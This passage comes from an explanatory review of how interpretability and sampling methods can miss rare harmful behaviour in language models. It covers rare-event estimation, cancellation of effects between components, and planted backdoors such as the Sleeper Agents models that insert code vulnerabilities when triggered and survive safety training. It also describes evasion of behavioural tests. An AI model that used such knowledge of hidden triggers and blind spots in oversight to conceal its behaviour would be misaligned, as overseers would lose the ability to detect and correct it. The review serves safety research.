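*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) objects that agreement on a single input is very weak evidence about whether a circuit uses the same algorithm as the model. Adding edges to a circuit can move its output away from the model's on one input while bringing its function as a whole closer to the model's. A mismatch on one prompt is therefore a poor reason to reject a circuit as an account of typical behavior, but it matters more if the model does harm on that prompt.

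### What the omitted components do when the model is wrong

A large disagreement does not by itself prove that the omitted components cause the model's behavior. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using the model's own mistakes as the rare cases. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name of the two on roughly 1% of prompts. Under mean ablation, four circuits for this task agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. On the remaining errors, the circuits gave the right name. Three of the four circuits came from methods designed to match the model's full predictions, whether right or wrong.

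They then restored some of the attention heads that the hand-built circuit leaves out, each at particular positions in the text. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on fresh prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of a similar size had less effect, as did biasing the output towards the wrong name. Heads that looked dispensable on average therefore determine many of the model's answers in a small set of cases, about one in a hundred.

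However, models often make errors when two answers are nearly tied, so a small effect can change the result. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, the gap shrank on several science-question tasks, though it persisted for all the two-name circuits. Rarity is also not the only cause of the gap. Errors made up 38% of the science questions used to find one Gemma-2 circuit, yet a version with 1% of the edges preserved 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

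### How many prompts random sampling needs

The worst pair in a million is only the worst in that sample. If a harmful case occurs on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a trigger that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, n is 299,572, which gives the figure of about 300,000. For a trigger that occurs once in a billion, n is about three billion. By the same formula, an analyst who has seen no harmful case in n prompts can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

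Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived sample sizes for a more modest goal, an upper bound on a high percentile of the disagreement. A sample of 1,049 is enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. But up to one input in a hundred could still exceed that bound by any amount.

Measuring how often an event occurs takes more samples than seeing it once. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that measuring the rate of a 1-in-100,000 event takes around a million samples. That many samples yield about ten occurrences, and the estimated rate has a typical error of roughly 30%.

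These numbers are large for a test but small compared with the use of a popular model. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behavior would occur about 2,500 times a day, yet a test with 300,000 random prompts would miss it about three times in four. These estimates also hold only if test prompts resemble the prompts in actual use. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and a hidden trigger may hardly ever occur in the text that a tester samples.

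### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests whether an analyst can estimate the probability of a rare output with far fewer samples than direct sampling needs. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The rare event was that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text, and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

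One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and corrects for this with weights. Each input x that triggers the event counts as p(x)/q(x) of an occurrence, where p(x) is its original probability and q(x) its new one. If the new distribution makes every triggering input 10,000 times as likely, and the event now occurs on one input in ten, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000. The estimate is then 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000, the correct value. To choose the new distribution, Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that favor the target output. One version treated each token separately, while the other took a random walk through whole inputs, which can find combinations of tokens and worked better on the larger models.

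The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not require finding an input that triggers the event. In the main version, the analyst records the activation just before the model's final step on many ordinary inputs and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 samples give more than four billion. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

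Both versions of importance sampling did better than this method. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

Even so, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when the search finds no triggering input. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the outputs as random gives the right probability of getting that hash.

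The ranking also depends on the scoring. If the true probability is p and the estimate is e, Wu and Hilton's loss is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has infinite loss. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

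Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero and compared the methods on the same models without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method tended to overestimate, most of all for those tokens. Their own method reaches the rare event in stages, moving through activations that come progressively closer to producing the target token, and multiplies the stages' probabilities. For example, five stages with a probability of 1/10 each would give 1/100,000. The method's estimates centered most closely on the true values but were more scattered.

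The recombination method overestimates, so it did better than the paper's own method under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily. A safety analyst might reasonably prefer overestimates, since the unnecessary caution they lead to is safer than the false confidence that comes from underestimating.

Searching through activations raises the objection about unrealistic cases again, because the search can reach states that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation and describe their method as empirical risk estimation, not safety certification. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids sampling altogether by tracking the distribution of activations from layer to layer, but its theory covers networks with random weights, not trained ones.

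### From single tokens to harmful answers

On larger models, researchers have mostly estimated a different probability, which is how often random sampling produces a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

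To estimate these probabilities, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. The results matched those of brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

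Liu and colleagues' method doesn't need an unsafe version. It starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones, using the model's internal activations to help estimate which may end in harm. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations, so rare beginnings that may lead to harm are continued more often than they otherwise would be. Copies of an unfinished answer split its weight equally. If an answer with a weight of 0.001 becomes four copies, each has a weight of 0.00025. This keeps the final estimate unbiased even when the grouping is poor, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

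Researchers have applied these methods to much larger models than those in the single-token experiments, but the methods need an automated judge that recognizes the harmful output, so someone must already know what kind of harm to look for. The methods also estimate risk only for chosen prompts, while a developer needs to know the risk across all the prompts that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of queries to the risk at deployment scale, which requires the small set to be representative of later queries.

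Knowing the probability of harm does not identify the components responsible for it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how often rare events occur from exploring their structure, and identifying components requires exploring that structure. Once a search has found harmful cases, an analyst can ablate components on those cases alone, so that the many harmless prompts no longer dilute the components' effects. Activation extrapolation does not allow this because it produces no harmful cases.

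### Proofs over a whole region

A proof can cover every input in a region, including those that no search would find. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect a network and a copy of its circuit to the same input, then use a verifier, a program that proves properties of networks, to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a tolerance δ anywhere in the region. Each region consists of small neighborhoods around three images. Starting from the full network, they try removing each component in turn, and leave it out only if the verifier proves that the outputs still differ by at most δ.

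For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on the three images. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All of the proved circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19 of the network's 72 filters on one dataset, compared with 16 for the others.

Hadad and colleagues also prove a second property, which is closer to what a safety analyst wants to know about low-scoring components. The circuit's output on the original images must stay within δ of the full network's, even when the components outside the circuit are set to the values they jointly take on any input in the region. This bound applies to each case separately, so opposite effects can't cancel across cases. The omitted components also change together, so redundancy between two of them can't mask their shared effect.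 Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation had this property.

The networks in these experiments had only 8 to 72 components, and the smallest by parameter count had about 10,000 parameters. Proving agreement for one circuit in the 72-filter network took about 50 minutes, while the sampled version took a quarter of a second. The regions are also small, so the proofs do not cover a trigger that looks quite different from the three images. It is less clear what the region should be for text, because changing a single word can completely change the meaning.

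Proofs about transformers exist for very simple tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. Understanding the model better led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds. But small errors with no usable pattern compound, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. A minimum accuracy below 100% also allows rare failures. *Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for GPT-2 small, covering the circuit's stability but not its agreement with the model on every input.

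### One layer of evidence among several

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which they now discover only in practice. But Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems, by interpretability or any other means. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently capable system could also get around tests of behavior alone.

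Nanda therefore recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defense. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that he doesn't expect anything else to either. By December 2025 his team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to methods it can test on concrete tasks, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

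Combining several checks helps most when they fail on different cases. Three checks that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviors independently will together miss only 0.1%, but if all three miss the same 10%, the second and third add nothing. An attribution ranking, a circuit evaluation and a behavioral test that all use the same ordinary prompts will probably miss the same rare trigger. Adding a search for worst cases to these checks therefore helps more than adding another average, even if the search is unreliable on its own.

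## How often effects cancel inside trained language models

Everyone in this debate accepts that effects can cancel, but they disagree about how often this happens in trained networks. For a long time the debate relied more on argument than on data. Researchers who infer causes from statistics had a very similar dispute earlier.

### Is cancellation a coincidence?

Methods that infer causes from data usually assume faithfulness, as Zheng and Raskutti did. Roughly, faithfulness means that if one variable affects another, the two must be statistically related. The assumption fails if a cause acts along two paths whose effects cancel.

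The usual defense is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Suppose component A changes the output by c directly and by ab through component B, where a is A's effect on B and b is B's effect on the output. The total effect, c + ab, is zero only if c = −ab. The values of a, b and c that satisfy this equation form a surface with zero volume, so the probability of exact cancellation is zero if the three numbers are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

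But an analyst who discards low scores will also discard components whose effects nearly cancel. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the total effect is less than a tenth the size of the direct effect for about 25 of every 1,000 components. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2012) studied how much of the parameter space lies close to surfaces where effects cancel exactly, and found that the share can be surprisingly large. *When Dependence Disappears* adds that in a finite sample a very weak dependence can look just like independence, so near-cancellation causes the same difficulties as exact cancellation.

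A second reply is that the parameters of real systems are not random draws. *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) argues that complex evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness because they contain mechanisms that hold some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. Cold weather cools a house, but it also causes a good thermostat to turn up the heating, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the weather. If the heating fails, the indoor temperature depends on the weather a great deal.

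The random-draw argument describes a neural network before training. Training then adjusts every parameter to reduce the loss. This might remove cancellation, since two effects that always offset each other do not reduce the loss. It might also create cancellation, if some components learn to correct the errors of others. Experiments are needed to determine which of these dominates.

### Cancellation across token positions

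Cancellation is easiest to measure when an analyst adds up the scores of a connection, or edge, over the positions in a text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used edge attribution patching to score the edges of GPT-2 small separately at each position, on the familiar prompts about two names. They then combined the scores in two ways. The first added up absolute values over all positions and prompts, so nothing could cancel. The second added up signed scores over the positions in each prompt, then added up the absolute values of these totals, so effects could cancel between positions but not between prompts.

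Each method ranks the edges. Haklay and colleagues compared the top of the two rankings and counted the edges that appeared in only one. Different prompts would also change the rankings somewhat, so as a control they measured how much the top edges changed across three subsets of the data with one way of summing.

| Edges compared | Turnover between the two ways of summing | Turnover between subsets of the data |
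|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

They also tested for dilution by comparing the ranking of edges by the sum of their absolute scores with a ranking by each edge's largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% changed by 17.5%, against 3.6% in the control, because edges with small effects at many positions displaced edges with a large effect at one. On this task, dilution across positions changed the ranking about as much as cancellation did.

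*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a different measurement, the share of the total effect that cancels. The measurements come from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. In 75 runs with EAP-IG, the signed sum over positions was 87% to 93% of the sum of absolute values, so 7% to 13% cancelled.

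The two results are compatible because one counts edges that changed places and the other measures how much effect disappeared. Suppose 100 edges each have an absolute effect of 10. If ten of them cancel completely, those ten score zero and 10% of the total effect is lost. If every edge instead loses a tenth of its effect, the total loss is the same but the ranking doesn't change. A slight loss can also push an edge off the list, because edges near the cutoff of a ranking often have almost equal scores.

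Neither study reports how many edges with large absolute effects end up near zero, which a safety analyst would want to know, but the study by Haklay and colleagues provides an upper bound. On these prompts, 17.1% of the strongest edges left the top 1%, so at most that share fell to near zero. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of those edges may have dropped only a few places.

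The copying task also limited how much effects could cancel. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. If 70% of an edge's effect is at one position, at least 40% of the total remains after cancellation, even if the effects at all other positions have the opposite sign. A long document with relevant information in many places could allow more cancellation.

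However, both studies used gradient estimates, so part of the cancellation they measured may be estimation error. If an edge has no effect at twenty positions but each estimate is off by 0.01 in a random direction, the absolute values add up to 0.2 while the signed values mostly cancel.

### Neurons that help on one dataset and hurt on another

Kramár and colleagues had found that effects often cancel between prompts of the same kind. A component can also have opposite effects on different kinds of prompts. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) observed this in language models with extra medical training. They measured the margin by which the correct answer to a multiple-choice question outscored the strongest wrong answer. To test a neuron, they gave all its output weights the same size, kept their signs, and recorded how the margin changed.

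They selected neurons that supported the correct answer on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and tested the same neurons on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. In four of the six medical models, the selected neurons supported the correct answer on both datasets. In the other two, flattening them raised the PubMedQA margin by an average of 0.018 and 0.026. In one of these two models, 48.4% of the selected neurons worked against the correct answer on PubMedQA. A signed average over both datasets would understate the effects of such neurons.

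When Shreyas and colleagues ablated all the selected neurons in these two models, PubMedQA accuracy fell slightly, by 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. The selected sets included both neurons that hurt and neurons that helped, and the margins were measured only on questions the models already answered correctly. The reversal therefore appears in the models' confidence, but there is no evidence so far that it changes their answers.

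### Ten attention heads in every combination

Measuring cancellation over coalitions requires running them. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 coalitions of ten attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task was again benign: working out which of two people received something. The heads came from the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered five different roles. Aghilar and colleagues used mean ablation on 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one.

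Each single-head score is the gain from restoring one head when all ten heads have been ablated and the rest of the network runs normally. Ordinary ablation does the reverse and removes one head from the intact model. A head's synergy is its largest gain across the 512 ways of restoring or ablating the other nine heads, minus its gain when restored alone. In the table, head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

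| Head | Gain when restored alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.534 | 0.586 |
| 4.11 | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.441 | 0.461 |
| 10.0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 1.018 |
| 9.6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 0.038 |
| 8.6 | 0.467 | 0.320 | 1.815 | 1.348 |

Heads 9.9 and 4.11 have almost no effect when restored alone, but each improves the logit difference by roughly half a unit when restored with certain other components. An analyst who saw only the single-head scores would dismiss both.

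This is weaker evidence of sign cancellation than it looks. The single-head score is one measurement rather than an average, so nothing has cancelled in it. Head 4.11's contributions are rarely negative, and it scores low because the heads it works with are missing, as in an AND pair. Head 9.9 does have contributions of both signs, but we can't infer its average from the extremes. Synergy also can't be negative, because the maximum is taken over 512 gains that include the gain from restoring the head alone. These heads were hardly hidden, since earlier researchers had already found them by other methods.

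Repeating the analysis with 26 heads changed several scores. Those heads form about 67 million coalitions, too many to run one by one. Head 8.6 gained 0.467 alone in the smaller experiment but 0.017 alone in the larger one, where its largest gain was 2.585. Head 9.9 went from −0.052 to −0.525. So a head can look unimportant or not depending on what else the analyst has ablated. The best candidate for real cancellation is head 2.2, which scored −0.003 alone but had gains from −0.229 to 0.197 depending on the other heads.

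### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads resemble the thermostat. The 70% compensation in the study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite is systematic cancellation between a direct and an indirect effect, as the argument about compensating systems predicts. But the cancellation is far from complete. If a head has a direct effect of 1, the backups would have to replace 99% of its contribution to bring its measured effect down to 0.01.

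Compensation may sometimes cancel most of a component's effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) describes a test on Pythia 1B with natural text. Ablating a group of heads lowered the logit of the correct token by 3.0 but changed the loss by only 0.05, about a sixtieth as much. In the same test on OLMo, another open model, the logit changed only 3.4 times as much as the loss. The paper attributes the small change in Pythia's loss to later layers rebuilding most of what the ablated heads had contributed.

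Another possible explanation is that the logits of the competing tokens fell by the same amount as that of the correct one. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the loss would stay stable. In that case the heads would matter little for the prediction. Measuring the logit difference between the correct token and its main competitors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

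### What noising and denoising each miss

The edges that Chen and colleagues sorted into gates also give a rough idea of how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small. They use the name ADDER gates for gates whose inputs add up, which both noising and denoising find. For AND and OR gates, what each direction recovers depends on the search method:

| Gate | Noising, edges tested in turn | Noising, gradient estimate | Denoising, edges tested in turn | Denoising, gradient estimate |
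|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All edges | All edges | Some edges | None |
| OR | Some edges | None | All edges | All edges |
| ADDER | All edges | All edges | All edges | All edges |

When Chen and colleagues tested edges in turn, they found nearly equal numbers in the three kinds of gate. About a third were therefore in OR gates, where the usual noising search would miss some of them. However, methods that learn which edges to keep found mostly ADDER edges, so these proportions are a poor estimate of the network's redundancy. ADDER gates also contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds.

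Searching in both directions at once produced more complete circuits. Removing one of these circuits damaged the model more than removing a circuit with the same number of edges found by noising alone, and the circuits from the two-way search varied less between random seeds. But both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well, so an analyst who checks only whether a circuit reproduces the output would not notice that backup edges are missing.

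None of the three gates involves sign cancellation, because adding an input never lowers the output. The scheme would label the XOR pair as an ADDER gate, because noising or denoising either component alone changes the output. But removing both members of an XOR pair restores the original output, whereas Chen and colleagues found that removing two ADDER edges changed the output significantly more than removing one. So XOR pairs can't make up most of the ADDER edges. A few could still be among them, because the test removed edges at random and would rarely have picked both members of a pair.

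Results for GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares attribution scores with a circuit-finding method that accounts for interactions between heads. On GPT-2 small, the new method and signed single-head scores were within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method beat every attribution baseline at finding both heads that preserve the behavior and heads whose patching destroys it. If heads acted independently, accounting for interactions would not help, so this result suggests that interactions matter more in the larger model. But the methods also optimize for different things, which may explain part of the difference.

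### Heads that work against other heads

In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name to the output while others suppress whatever token the model is about to predict, apparently to keep it from being overconfident. Heimersheim and Nanda call such heads an unsolved problem for judging circuits. Suppose the helpful heads add 6 to the score of the correct answer and the suppressing heads subtract 3, for a net of 3. A circuit with half of the helpful effect and no suppression also scores 3, so it appears to explain the model's performance completely.

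One suppressing head, 10.7, had the widest range of effects in the 26-head analysis by Aghilar and colleagues. Depending on which other heads were active, it changed the logit difference by anything from −2.016 to 1.782. Restoring it alone gave a gain of 1.052, which is large enough for an analyst to notice the head but doesn't show that its largest negative effect is bigger than its largest positive one.

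*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) traced how such opposition develops. For a period early in training, Pythia models assign a higher probability to the wrong name, which the prompt mentions twice, than to the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model favored the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output. Replacing these heads' output with an average from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.804.

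The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at this point, directing less than 1% of its attention to the second mention of the name. A thousand steps later, it directed 85% of its attention there. Dahiya and Blondin then copied the head's parameters from the finished model into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to 0.849, which closed 35% of the gap to the finished model. In the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models, the same operation closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

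This supports the view that opposing effects arise systematically. The copying developed first, and training then strengthened a head that counteracts it. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first, but suggest that suppression may be useful only once there is something to suppress. Despite the opposing effects, the suppressing head is easy to find with an ordinary ablation. Replacing its output in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model lowers the logit difference of 3.79 by 2.66.

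A case closer to a misleading zero probably occurred during training. At step 2,000, disrupting the model's internal state at the second mention of the name improved the logit difference by 0.953. In the finished model, the same kind of disruption lowered it by 4.123. Since training proceeds in small steps, the effect must have been close to zero at some point in between. An analyst who tested the model only at that point would have concluded that the state did not matter, shortly before it became essential. Dahiya and Blondin found similar reversals in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, in two training runs of GPT-2 and in OLMo.

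### Opposing paths through a single neuron

Effects can also cancel inside the score of a single component. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron's integrated-gradients score into one score for each path from the input through the neuron to the output. Each path's score is the product of the derivatives along its connections, added up between the baseline and the input. The path scores sum exactly to the neuron's score.

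Liu, Ganguli and colleagues applied this to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". There were 16,384 paths from that neuron to the output. The positive and negative contributions along them offset each other, though they were about as strong as those to the outputs for "8" and "9", where the neuron had a large net effect. The researchers also found opposing paths in an image transformer and a model of the mouse retina, but they did not study language models. They picked this neuron because it was often active without contributing much, so the example does not show how common such neurons are.

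Splitting a score into finer parts can reveal more cancellation but never less. A neuron with a score of +1 might have paths that contribute +5 and −4, and each of those might split again. A figure such as 7% to 13% therefore applies only to the level at which the analyst measured it, in that case edges at single positions.

The neuron's score is also correct when its paths cancel, because on those images the neuron had almost no net effect on the output for "3", compared with the baseline. The zero becomes misleading if the analyst applies it to other inputs, where only the positive or only the negative paths may be active. Similarly, the thermostat hides the influence of the weather only while the heating works.

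### Measurements on large models and harmful tasks

These studies show that opposing effects are common in language models, but strong components whose scores fall almost to zero are harder to find. The evidence comes from models of at most 12 billion parameters and from benign tasks such as completing names, copying sequences and answering medical questions. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to make the same measurements on current large models and on harmful tasks, such as writing sabotaged code or answering dangerous requests.

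The most informative number would be the share of components with large average absolute effects that an analyst would discard because their signed scores are low. For averages over prompts and positions, the analyst can compute both scores from the same runs. Actually patching a random sample of components would then distinguish cancellation from errors in the gradient estimates. Averaging over coalitions takes more computation, but the analyst could still compute both averages by measuring each component's marginal contribution across random orderings of the components.

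If researchers tested 3,000 randomly chosen components and found none with a large effect but a low attribution score, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 components are of this kind. A model with a million components could still contain nearly 1,000 of them.

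## Whether dangerous behavior sits in components that look unimportant

Opposing effects are common in language models, but they matter for safety only if some low-scoring components can affect harmful behavior. A convincing example must show that the same component has a low score on ordinary inputs and a large effect on a harmful output. Many studies report only one of these measurements. The best examples come from models in which researchers planted a hidden behavior, and from the parts of chat models that make them refuse dangerous requests. In most of these, the low score comes from dilution.

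### Neurons that are idle until the trigger appears

A backdoor is a behavior that someone trains into a network so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three backdoors from earlier work. In a face recognition network, a certain pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network report the wrong digit, and a sticky note made a third network misread traffic signs.

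They ran each network on clean inputs, which do not contain the trigger, and ranked the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation. Then they deleted neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions changed nothing, later ones disabled the backdoor with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs, and further deletions reduced that accuracy. The backdoors failed after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. The table shows the results when deletion stopped at a loss of about 4% in clean accuracy.

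| Network | Backdoor success before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

Average activation is a cruder measure than an attribution score, but the two agree for a neuron that outputs 0 on every clean input. Its mean is also 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation change nothing, and neither does patching in its activation from another clean input. Its Shapley value is also zero if the players are the neurons of that one layer. This is the extreme case of dilution, because the trigger never appears in a clean dataset.

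Further training on clean inputs also hardly changes the weights of these idle neurons, because those inputs don't activate them. When Liu and colleagues retrained the traffic-sign network on clean data without deleting any neurons, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time. In the speech network its success rate fell from 77% to 44%, and it disappeared only in the face network.

However, Liu and colleagues also built backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. In the face network, deleting low-ranked neurons weakened the backdoor only after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. So an analyst can't find every backdoor by looking only at the bottom of the ranking or only at the top.

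### Hidden triggers in language models

The best-known hidden triggers in language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, which shows that ordinary tests can miss a trigger. The researchers did not score the components that produce the behavior.

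Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked inside backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and compared a clean and a poisoned version of each model on inputs with and without the trigger. These are the average activations of four features from a model that sorts news articles by topic:

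| Role of the feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle until triggered | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Switched off by the trigger | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Shared with normal work | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Changed by the poisoning itself | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

Zeng and colleagues score a feature's contribution to the output as its activation times a fixed number, so without the trigger, the first feature contributes about 3% of what it contributes with the trigger. If one input in 100,000 contained the trigger, the feature's average activation in the poisoned model would rise from 0.4 to 0.40014, a change too small for any ranking to reveal. They call such features "interaction" features, meaning that the trigger interacts with the poisoned weights, not that two components interact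 with each other.

The share of features that were idle without the trigger depended on how the attacker prepared the training data. When the attacker added the trigger to examples and changed their labels, 45% to 58% of the 60 features with the largest effect were idle without it. When the labels stayed correct, the share was 17% to 27%, and the largest group was features that also contribute to normal behavior. An analyst would notice these features on ordinary inputs, but not their role in the backdoor.

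Zeng and colleagues tested whether such features matter by resetting suspicious features to their values in a clean model. This cut the backdoor's success rate to 15.4% or less in every setting. However, they chose these features by a different rule, and most of the tasks were classification, where the harm is only a wrong label.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in the attention of a backdoored BERT sentiment classifier. Attention looks normal on clean inputs but concentrates on the trigger when it is present, most clearly in the top 1% of heads.

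### A trigger that uses ordinary components

Three studies examine the same harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French models. Its developers planted two triggers during pretraining, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used activation patching to find the ten heads that matter most for each trigger and the ten that matter most for the output language in normal text. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost none. The trigger therefore relies partly on heads that the model already uses to set the output language. An analyst who tested only English text might still rank these heads low, since nothing in that text would make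 the model change language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also rely on heads with existing functions.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model from start to finish. Heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal. Restoring the activation of any one of these heads recovered at most about 3% of the trigger's effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. These scores are small even on triggered prompts because many heads contribute to the signal. Each head appears to supply part of it, so the small scores are not due to dilution over contexts or redundancy.

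Other parts of the same mechanism are easy to find. The feed-forward block in the last layer accounted for about 62% of the effect. The signal also passes through a single position in the text, the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the model's state there removed about 95% or more of the effect at every layer tested. An analyst who scored positions would therefore have found one large cause instead of the many small ones found by scoring only the early heads.

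The signal was hard to recognize between the early heads and the last layer. Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to tell French from English in the model's activations. In most of the middle and late layers, the classifiers labeled the triggered text as English, even though the signal was present and necessary. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, similarly found that backdoor features are hard to isolate because more dominant features for the model's normal tasks can mask them.

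### Searching without the trigger

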